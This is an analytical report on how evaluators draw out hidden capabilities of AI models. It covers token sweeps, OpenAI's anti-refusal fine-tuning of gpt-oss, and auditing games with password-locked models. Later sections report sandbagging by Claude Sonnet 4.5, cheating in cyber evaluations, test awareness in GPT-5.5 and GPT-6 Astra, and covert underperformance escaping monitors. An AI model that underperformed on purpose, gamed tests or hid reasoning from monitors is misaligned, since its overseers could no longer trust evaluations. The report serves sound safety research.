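| Tasks | Mostly long tasks with tools | Four sets of questions |
| Tokens counted | Everything processed in one attempt | Output for a whole benchmark |
| What the curve follows | The same model as it keeps working | The ten best runs at each level of token use |
| Repeated attempts | Included in some tests | Not covered |

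AISI's token budgets are much larger than the totals estimated for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models trained with about a tenth of the computing power of larger models needed 1.6 million output tokens across the entire benchmark to match a score the larger models reached with 111,000. AISI's low setting is 2.5 million tokens for one attempt at one task.

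Ruiloba Portilla's curves also combine runs from different models. The runs that used the most tokens may come from models that are wordier but no more capable, in which case the curve would flatten or fall even if every model improved with more tokens. The curve therefore can't show where a particular model stops improving. The budget at which scores peaked has also generally grown over time, so the point where an older model levelled off is a poor guide to where a new one will. In 2024, for example, the scores of METR's GPT-4 agents had levelled off by 500,000 tokens.

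The two sides largely agree on Humanity's Last Exam, where they overlap. Without feedback, five of the six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off before 5 million tokens, though all did so after the usual limit of 64,000.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, rating their solutions on a scale like the one used for chess players. Every system kept improving, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens added less than the one before. Earlier that year, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that performance plateaued in longer runs across ten leading models. It excluded methods that compress the record of a run, such as AISI's compaction. Some reported plateaus may therefore occur because models lose track of a long history, and better harnesses could remove them.

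So AISI's results are the better guide to hacking, and Ruiloba Portilla's are the better guide to tests where a model answers questions without tools. Neither shows that performance rises without limit. Even AISI's steady gain per doubling of the token budget means each extra token adds less than the last.

### Minimum informative budgets

If a model's score is still rising when its tokens run out, the score reflects the budget as much as the model. AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets that avoid this problem, by checking whether a model's reach (the tasks it can solve at all) has stopped growing. For example, if a model solved 50 tasks with 10 million tokens, 54 with 20 million, 56 with 40 million and still 56 with 80 million, the minimum informative budget for that model, harness and set of tasks would be about 40 million tokens. AISI does not appear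 to have published a figure as of late November 2026.

The check can give false reassurance. If testers had scored The Last Ones only on full completion, the result would have been zero at 5, 10 and 20 million tokens, which looks like a plateau. Counting the steps completed avoids that mistake. Reach can also stop growing because the model has run out of tasks to solve. If the longest task in a set takes 12 hours, the set can't show whether the model could do a 20-hour one.

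Irregular proposed another measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the limit is so low that few attempts finish, then falls, then rises again as hopeless attempts drag on. Take ten invented attempts at one task:

| Limit per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10 | 1 | $10.00 |
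| $4 | $30 | 6 | $5.00 |
| $10 | $52 | 7 | $7.43 |

The cheapest limit is $4, which is useful for estimating what an attack would cost a criminal who wants value for money. Finding hidden capability requires a higher limit, because on a harder task the only success might come after $8 of spending.

Individual runs are fairly cheap. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. McFadyen and colleagues list a limit of about $80 per run on The Last Ones. At the $10 average, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, less than half the prize money Palisade offered for its first contest.

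Testing is becoming more expensive, however. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing, and it avoided 57% to 97% of planned runs in trials on public benchmarks. The tool requires more data when successes are very rare, because a safety test may be meant to find even one success. It saves money by reducing the number of runs, but each run of a task that needs 100 million tokens still uses that many.

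### What a token sweep can find

A larger token budget is a local improvement by the three tests used here, even though it may add 12 hours to a time horizon. It fails the ceiling test because most of AISI's curves had not flattened at the old budget, so they implied no ceiling to exceed. The extra tokens moved each model further along the same curve.

Larger token budgets also helped with some other kinds of work. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25%, with similar gains in mathematics and academic questions. The gains did not extend to HealthBench, and on SWE-Bench Pro they had nearly stopped by the benchmark's usual upper limit of 16 million tokens.

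On AISI's hacking tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models almost always gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to succeed. That improvement probably came mostly from training. Compaction may have helped too, but AISI says it can't precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's.

A token sweep is still a sensible first use of an elicitation budget because it takes money and time but no new ideas. It shows whether a low score came from a low token limit, and it gives some basis for forecasting performance at higher limits. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of tokens adds the same amount, the gain is about 5 percentage points per doubling, so testers could expect roughly 35% at 100 million.

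They would also have to check how the model succeeded, since a longer run gives it more chances to find a loophole. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The 35% forecast applies only to the harness that produced the first two scores. AISI deliberately uses a simple harness, and McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound for the same reason. A better harness could beat the forecast by a wide margin, as one did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC games.

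## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss as an attacker would

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can change the model itself by training it further, as well as changing the harness and token budget they use with it. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a private copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That copy still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on most of the company's tests. Nobody appears to have measured whether outside developers have since done better.

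### Why open weights raise the stakes

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe the release of weights as a one-way step, since a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. The developer also can't see who is using the copies, or for what. (The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.)

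Further training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to teams with resources comparable to a developer's. They stress that the groups help one another. One professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users can then download it. A developer therefore has to estimate what the most capable people will get out of the weights, even if most users would never try to do the same.

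Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this describes only the released version, which attackers can retrain. For gpt-oss they used malicious fine-tuning, which means they trained the model as an attacker would before releasing it and tested the result. This training may add new abilities as well as reveal existing ones, but an attacker benefits either way.

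### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker who can collect specialist data and has good tools for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at practice tasks. They also assumed the attacker has a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing power or staff time its own experiment used.

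The attacker is assumed to be unable to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but the budget is generous by that standard. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the training run for the larger model took 2.1 million GPU hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, a seven-figure sum like the attacker's budget. The imagined attacker mainly lacks the expertise and data for a new model, and the money for the trial runs before the final one.

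OpenAI trained its private copies in two ways. Anti-refusal training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. OpenAI then used capability training to try to improve the model in one field. It trained the biology version on specialist data and on using a web browser, and the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a browser. For both, OpenAI used the same internal training software as for its reasoning models.

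OpenAI's safety framework also tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left it out because gpt-oss was far from the company's threshold and they doubted that a little more training would change that.

### How the trained model scored

OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had already judged o3 to be below High in both biology and hacking, so Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with o3. For biology, they also compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

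| Tests | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four of OpenAI's tests | One point ahead on one, behind on three | Generally the best, clearly ahead on one test |
| Biology, SecureBio's tests | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 3 points behind | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Neither solved any without hints | Not compared |

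Testers at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, judged the trained gpt-oss less reliable than o3 overall, despite the similar average. The one-point lead over o3 also did not hold for the slightly later version of gpt-oss covered in the model card, where o3 comes first on that test too.

In biology, training raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the trained copy scored above the human expert baseline. The trained copy still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it on extra material for that task.

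The training barely helped with hacking, and the small gain on professional puzzles was within the margin of error. The original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking test, so the training had no refusals to remove. The browser also added little, and in 74% of runs the trained model didn't try to use it. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes in calling its tools, or gave up on promising approaches too soon, not because it lacked security knowledge.

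Wallace and colleagues then tried other ways to raise the hacking score. They trained the model on successful runs by a stronger one, and separately had it propose several actions at each step and choose the best. No method added more than four points. They also estimated how far repeated attempts could take an attacker, using a version of the usual formula for independent tries:

success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* = *k*ᵃ

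Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, *k* is the number of attempts, and *a* accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If *a* is 1, the attempts are independent. If *a* is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. For a task with a 10% chance per attempt, that lowers the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from almost 100% to 65%.

The fitted curve implied that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional puzzles. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

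None of these results was a regime change. The hacking gain fails the ceiling test because it may be zero, and practice on easier puzzles carried over poorly to the professional ones. The ceiling test is inconclusive for biology, where much of the gain came from removing refusals, which METR's guidelines would class as spurious failures. The biology gain also appeared on tests outside the training data, though OpenAI had built some of that data to resemble those tests. Returns did not improve either, since having the model answer a biology question many times and taking the most common answer brought no further gain.

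### What the results justified

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded from the experiment that even this training had not brought gpt-oss-120b to High capability in biology or hacking. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

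The second claim depends on what competitors have already published. SecureBio had compared the trained gpt-oss only with DeepSeek's model and found it generally ahead. But Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that both were competitive with the trained gpt-oss, so its release no longer advanced the field as it would have a few weeks earlier.

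In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a shifting standard, under its own rules and without outside oversight. This is a good objection, and Wallace and colleagues partly anticipate it. They warn that a series of releases, each adding very little, could together bring open models to a dangerous level, so developers must also consider absolute risk.

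In its comparison, OpenAI did not retrain the other open models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. This flaw made OpenAI's second claim more cautious, because a fairer comparison would have made gpt-oss look like less of an advance.

### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise its method. They received details of the training data and an early draft of the paper, and had an hour to question its authors. METR also read records of a trial run on an older model, o4-mini. METR's recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether to release the model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR reports that the approval process led to the removal of a reference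 to the confidential draft but changed none of METR's conclusions.

METR made 17 recommendations. Seven concerned elicitation, six asked for more evaluations, one proposed a safeguard, and three requested other information. It marked six as highly urgent:

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols | Fixed a version that overstated scores and reran every model |
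| Train on data more like that test | Added artificial examples |
| Show how scores change with more computing power at test time | Published curves, which METR counted for one evaluation |
| State the attacker's assumed computing power, skill and data | Added a description to the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results after anti-refusal training alone |
| Publish clear criteria for High capability | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

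METR cared about ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's other three biology evaluations, so it was the only one on which a model close to the High threshold still fell short. An error in that test could therefore have affected the whole judgment.

METR judged that OpenAI carried out eight of the 17 recommendations, including five of the seven on elicitation but only two of the six on further evaluations. OpenAI counted nine, probably because it included the request for clear criteria, which METR regards as only partly met.

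Across all three reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations. It explained why it had declined three urgent ones, without identifying who had made them:

- One reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts at each step and keep the best, on every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little from repeating it on the rest.
- Another proposal was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.
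- The third was to measure what an attacker could do by using a closed model and turning to an open one whenever the closed model refused. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless stand-in questions it used, so the test would reveal little.

The third reply is reasonable for those tests but doesn't settle the reviewer's question. A closed model that answers harmless stand-ins for dangerous questions may still refuse a real attacker's requests, and an open model would then be useful for those requests.

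METR concluded that OpenAI had addressed all six urgent points at least in part. METR's main remaining concern was that the criteria were unpublished. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but shared neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can't tell how close the trained model's scores came to High capability. Nobody had asked METR to judge whether gpt-oss was safe to release, and METR did not conclude that it was.

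### What outsiders did with gpt-oss

Figures from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, imply that gpt-oss had at least twice as many first-month downloads as DeepSeek R1, the best-known open model of early 2025. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a later open model, had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss, and 10% as many as DeepSeek R1.

Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of all its derivatives, or an estimate of what their makers spent. Individual cases suggest that spending varies widely. The maker of *CyberOSS-CVE*, a version of gpt-oss-20b trained on records of known software flaws, did a 100-step trial run on one GPU, which probably cost a few dollars. At the other end, the software company Cosine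 further trained gpt-oss-120b using its own process for an investment bank, which had found the original too inaccurate and unreliable. Cosine's *First look* describes training aimed at software engineering.

Cosine's work had a harmless purpose, but Wallace and colleagues note that harmless training can produce dangerous abilities. They attributed most of gpt-oss's hacking failures to poor general skill as an agent. Training the model to manage its time and tools better on programming tasks might therefore unintentionally improve its hacking. Nobody appears to have tested whether this has happened.

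No published work appears to show a version of gpt-oss beating OpenAI's scores in biology or hacking, but this is weak evidence that none could, because few people have tried to find out. The published results for *RhythmAI Cybersec 20B*, another security model built on gpt-oss-20b, show how well it predicts its training text, not how many puzzles it solves. Outsiders also can't repeat some of OpenAI's biology tests, because the company keeps the questions private to stop models from learning the answers. Someone who wanted to use a better version for crime would have no reason to publish its scores.

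Results with other open models show that outsiders can achieve more than OpenAI's small hacking gain might suggest. In *Feyospace-v1*, a team of seven (Li, W et al., 2026) reports that further training improved three such models by an average of about 24% on a security benchmark.

### Tests of open models in 2026

The closest later counterpart comes from Thinking Machines, an American AI company that released the weights of its model Inkling in July 2026 and also released those of a smaller version. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company trained both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on biology, chemistry and hacking, among other dangers. The compliant versions remained comparable to existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling for various harms and found no meaningful increase in real-world risk.

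Thinking Machines' search, as the company describes it, was less demanding than OpenAI's. The company reports removing refusals but not training the models to get better at dangerous tasks, and it published neither scores nor a budget for the experiment. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists the model at 975 billion parameters, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Running Inkling takes at least four high-end GPUs, while gpt-oss-120b fits on one. That cost may keep hobbyists from retraining Inkling, but it wouldn't stop the attacker OpenAI imagined, who has a seven-figure budget.

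Tse and colleagues call adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before any frontier open-weight release. They also recommend releasing a risky model in stages, and cite Z.AI, which gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners before publishing its weights. But developers have been slow to publish comparable evidence. When CAISI tested the earlier GLM-5.2, it noted that Z.AI had reported no results of its own on hacking benchmarks. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February 2026.

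The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI later tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3. TechInformed reports that it completed an attack on a simulated network that had no defenders. In a separate test, it tried to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine but did not reach the final goal of running its own code in any of 41 tasks. The strongest comparison models reached it in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes its hacking results as the best so far for an open model and adds that its safeguards did not block the work. CAISI warns that its overall estimate for Kimi K3 is unusually uncertain because it rests on one benchmark.

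These results show how much the standard of "no worse than existing open models" can shift as those models improve. In 2025 OpenAI could say that gpt-oss had solved none of the company's five simulated networks, but a developer in late 2026 could release a model far better at hacking and still claim that it added little to what existing open models could do.

### One skilled laboratory against many outsiders

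Wallace and colleagues hoped to find the most that attackers could do with gpt-oss. They argue that OpenAI has better training tools than almost any attacker, so if OpenAI can't make the model dangerous, others are unlikely to. The company also knew how it had built gpt-oss and had already trained it heavily on reasoning and tool use, which left less for an attacker to add.

One obvious weakness in this argument is that OpenAI had filtered dangerous biology out of the original training data, and an attacker might put it back. To test how much the filtering had weakened gpt-oss in biology, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained on about twice as much biology data. The two models did about equally well on biology tests. This suggests that putting the material back would bring no quick gains, though Wallace and colleagues accept that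 a more thorough attempt might help.

But better tools help most with the methods a laboratory chooses to try. OpenAI put most of its effort into reinforcement learning and only briefly investigated harnesses and other kinds of training. Wallace and colleagues list their simple harnesses, small training sets and incomplete range of skills among the reasons they may have underestimated the model.

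The harness is the most worrying of these gaps. Palisade's large gain on InterCode-CTF came mostly from fixing mundane faults in how the agent worked, and many of gpt-oss's failures in OpenAI's hacking tests were similar. A few outsiders with modest budgets and a better harness could plausibly beat a laboratory that spent its effort on training. OpenAI writes in the model card that its hacking scores are probably lower bounds, because better elicitation could raise them substantially.

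Outsiders also have more time than OpenAI, which had to finish before a release date. They can keep working for years, combine their discoveries, and use stronger models to produce training data that did not exist in 2025. Their total effort is hard to estimate, and most of it serves purposes other than crime, but once someone publishes a success, everyone can use it. METR points out that its review did not cover one such case, in which a biology start-up heavily retrains gpt-oss and then releases the new weights.

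Attackers also have less reason to use gpt-oss as time passes. By 2026, anyone looking for an open model to misuse had stronger ones to start from, so techniques that nobody had found for gpt-oss mattered less. This offers little reassurance about a model that leads the field when it is released, because it will attract the most effort and attackers will have no better open model to turn to.

OpenAI's experiment is therefore good evidence of what a well-funded team could do with reinforcement learning and simple tools soon after release. It is much better evidence than a count of refusals, but it does not establish an upper bound on what everyone else could do. That limitation matters more when the margin of safety is narrow. The margin looked wide in hacking, where the trained model solved none of the simulated networks. It was narrower in biology, where the trained model scored close to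 o3, and o3 was close enough to High capability that METR treated a single test as potentially decisive.

OpenAI could check its estimate with little effort by running the most popular versions of gpt-oss made by outsiders through its private tests. If one of them scored well above OpenAI's own trained copy, the difference would show how much the company had missed by working alone.

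## Searches for capabilities planted on purpose

Nobody could measure how much the searches described so far had missed, because nobody knew what there was to find. Researchers can measure this by planting capabilities themselves. They train a model to show a capability only under a set condition, such as a password in its instructions, then ask people who don't have the password to find the capability. The searchers' miss rate is the share of planted capabilities they fail to find. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by hiding fake weapons in luggage. METR has suggested testing elicitation procedures on such "locked" models.

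### What opens a lock

An early test of this kind, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover a hidden skill, even when they covered only a narrow range of tasks. When researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

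In 2025, *The elicitation game* compared more methods on ordinary locked models and on a new type built to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the skill from both types, while steering (adjusting a model's internal activity as it runs) failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the harder type. A team that checked its prompts only on multiple-choice questions could have believed it was missing almost nothing, then missed the programming skill entirely. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have enough access to do it.

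A newer method also works on the model's internals. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that pass information between the words of a text. When a model was underperforming, heads that normally work as a group became less connected. Switching off the heads that had changed most recovered more of the lost performance than switching off random heads did on average, in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping the heads. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. However, the researchers chose the heads by comparing honest and deliberately poor runs of the same model, and a tester looking for an unknown skill may have no honest run to compare.

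### The UK institute's auditing game

The most realistic test so far comes from the AI Security Institute and its partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two small teams against each other. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test. The red team prepared five models, two of them with hidden skills, and gave some of the five odd habits, such as switching languages, to cause false alarms. The blue team then had 160 working hours to identify the models with hidden skills. It could not train the models during that time, but it had another 80 hours in which it could.

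| Model | What it hid | Verdict after 160 hours | Verdict after 240 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Skills on many tasks | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Skill at hacking puzzles | Caught | Missed |
| Maple | Nothing | False alarm | Cleared |
| Baobab | Nothing | False alarm | False alarm |
| Yew | Nothing | False alarm | False alarm |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model it would be confident deploying. Yew was just a small model padded to look larger, and the team already had the original for comparison. The team expected more from a larger model, so it found Yew's ordinary failures suspicious.

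Prompting caused much of the difficulty. The blue team tried a range of instructions, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising gains. But honest models often gained as much as the locked ones, and Cedar gained less than Yew.

Fine-tuning on one correct worked example did much better, recovering the full hidden performance of both locked models. The blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time to try this technique on the hacking puzzles. Later analysis showed that the technique would have exposed Oak. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for contest entrants, the team's 240 hours would have cost $24,000.

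Other kinds of training were less useful. Training the models not to refuse requests recovered nothing, so a developer who only removes refusals, as Thinking Machines reports doing with Inkling, could miss a skill hidden in this way. Training on one task revealed Cedar's skills on other tasks, but not Oak's narrower skill. Testers who rely on fine-tuning may therefore have to guess which skill is missing before they can find it.

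Taylor and colleagues warn that they can't estimate a detection rate from so few models and a single blue team. The team caught two of the four locked models it faced, counting a practice round. Even if we treat those as four equal trials, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 7% to 93%.

### What an empty search is worth

Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden capability large enough to matter, and that their search would find it 60% of the time when the capability is there. Among 100 such models, 20 would have the capability, and the search would find it in 12 and miss it in 8. The search would also find nothing in the 80 models without it. In total, 88 searches would find nothing, and 8 of those would have missed a capability, so finding nothing lowers the chance of a hidden capability from 20% to about 9%.

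In general, if *p* is the chance before the search and *d* is the detection rate, then

chance after an empty search = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The answer depends heavily on both numbers. The first and last rows below use the ends of the interval from the auditing game:

| Detection rate | If the chance was 20% before | If it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 19% | 48% |
| 60% | 9% | 29% |
| 93% | 2% | 7% |

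If a search's detection rate is as uncertain as the blue team's, finding nothing could be very reassuring or almost meaningless. The prior probability that a released model has large hidden capabilities is also a guess, because nobody knows how many do.

A second search with the same detection rate would lower the 9% to about 4% if it were independent of the first, but would barely change it if both teams worked the same way.

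The formula assumes that a search never finds a capability the model lacks. The blue team raised false alarms, but these matter less to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do. If an honest model scores ten points higher with a better prompt, its users can get the same gain. A false alarm does matter if the developer wrongly concludes that the model was deceiving its testers, or if the search taught the model something new.

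### A lock is not an undiscovered technique

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* acknowledges that password locks differ from elicitation failures that might occur naturally. In a locked model, the whole skill is present but training suppresses it, so a small amount of further training can undo the suppression. Naptime improved GPT-4 Turbo's ability to find memory errors by giving it better tools, not by undoing any suppression. A team could therefore be excellent at unlocking models but never think to supply the tools a model needs.

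Locked models may also be a poor guide to models that hide skills for their own reasons. Taylor and colleagues suspect that locks are easier to remove, because a model with a goal might adapt to resist elicitation. But such a model might also reason about its plan in writing, where testers could read it, which a locked model has no need to do. The miss rate measured on locked models could therefore be too low or too high for models that hide skills on their own.

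A closer test would give a team an old model and harness for which someone has since found a much better technique. The organisers would know what there was to find and would have a real score for the team to beat. They would need searchers who had not heard of the discovery, who may be hard to find in such a small field.

### Apollo's check of GPT-5.5

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looks for models that underperform even though nobody trained them to. According to *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, it found evidence of strategic underperformance in a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

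In April 2026 Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in situations where a high score might lead the developer to remove a skill or block the model's release. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on two of the tests, with or without the incentive to fail. On a third, where it had a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was the first of its models tested by Apollo that did not underperform on any of these tasks.

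But in the third test, 52% of samples with the incentive, and 0% without it, contained written reasoning that showed at least moderate awareness of being tested for alignment. Some of the reasoning named the type of test. A model that recognises a test of its honesty may answer honestly for that reason, and behave differently when it believes the stakes are real.

The other 48% of samples, in which GPT-5.5 showed little or no sign of recognising the test, are more reassuring. Even if every wrong answer came from these samples, it still scored above 99% on them. This doesn't settle the question, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

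Later results are no easier to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy did not drop under an incentive to fail either, but on one of Apollo's tests it was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found that the model showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

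OpenAI also ran something close to a planted-capability test on GPT-6 Astra. It instructed the model to underperform secretly and checked whether its monitoring systems noticed. When the monitors could see only the model's reasoning, they noticed much less often than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch secret underperformance reliably. Because the model was following instructions, the test measured its ability to underperform secretly, not its tendency to do so.

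### Finding a skill or teaching it

When a search uses fine-tuning, a higher score may come from a skill the model already had or from one that the training gave it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a way to separate the two. They define a model's "accessible support" as the set of things it can produce within a limited budget for sampling and search. They count training as elicitation if it makes something in that set more likely, and as creation if it adds to the set.

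The distinction is about what a model can practically do because a language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability. Li and Liu analyse training that rewards good answers but penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In a simple case where every success earns the same extra reward *r*, their equations give

new odds of success = old odds × e^(*r*/*β*)

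where *β* is the strength of the penalty. If *r*/*β* is 10, training multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A model that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would then succeed 96% of the time, which looks like a new ability but is only a rare one made common. A model that succeeded once in a billion attempts would still succeed only once in about 45,000.

Some skills require a long chain of unlikely steps, and a model may never complete the chain no matter how often testers sample it. Li and Liu argue that training creates a capability when search, tools or new information let the model complete such a chain. This makes their definition of elicitation narrower than the one used here, which includes tools and fine-tuning. They also argue that the type of training doesn't determine whether a capability is new. Reinforcement learning may only amplify what a model already does, while copying a stronger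 model's solutions may teach it something new.

Testers can check whether the original model was already capable of a task by giving it many attempts. Even occasional success shows that it was. If it fails all 1,000 attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. The check can also miss a skill in a locked model, because the skill may never appear in ordinary attempts even though it is fully present.

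The amount of training is another clue. One worked example can't contain the answers to a whole test of varied questions, so if it raises the score a lot, the model probably had most of the skill already. Tic-tac-toe was an exception in the auditing game because the opponent always played the same way, so models could win every time by copying the moves in the example.

Training on even one example can make a hidden skill look larger than it was. Oak scored 13 points higher on the hacking puzzles when given its password, but gained about 35 points after training on one example. The lock can't account for the other 22 or so points. Oak may have learned something new from the example, or it may have used its tools better, which it could perhaps have done with a better prompt.

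Heavy fine-tuning makes it much harder to tell whether a model already had a skill or learned it during the fine-tuning, because thousands of examples can contain a great deal of new knowledge. How much that matters depends on what access people will have to the model. It mattered little for gpt-oss, because anyone can train its weights further. For a closed model that users can only prompt, a skill that appears only after months of training on specialist data is weak evidence of what those users could do. It is much better evidence of what a thief could do with stolen weights, if the thief could get similar data.

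## How large the search should be

Nobody knows how often an ordinary search would find a hidden capability, so a developer that finds nothing can't tell whether it has searched enough. Under the main rules, testers should get as much out of the model as likely attackers could. That standard is workable for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but much harder to meet once the weights are public, because everyone who downloads them can then search for as long as they like.

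### What the rules require

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, tests should draw out roughly as much capability as the attacker in a given threat scenario could. Testers use the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best harnesses available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model. But the framework sets no minimum for hours, money or teams. An independent commentary, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests.

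Because elicitation techniques keep improving, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability and promises to reassess its tests as needed. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to meet Californian and EU rules, keeps this principle and adds safety margins. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. In August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it does not appear to have published the new version.

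The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific about resources. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice. Developers must at least match what the relevant attackers could elicit. They must also match the model's expected use, for example by testing it with the tools a planned product will give it.

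The chapter also says testers should have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that lower scores, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Independent outsiders normally have to test the model too. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if it looked early for qualified outside testers and found none.

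The only numerical minimum these provisions give for the size of the effort is its duration. The chapter considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, but it sets no minimum team size. At eight hours a day, each tester would have 160 hours, and a team of five would have 800.

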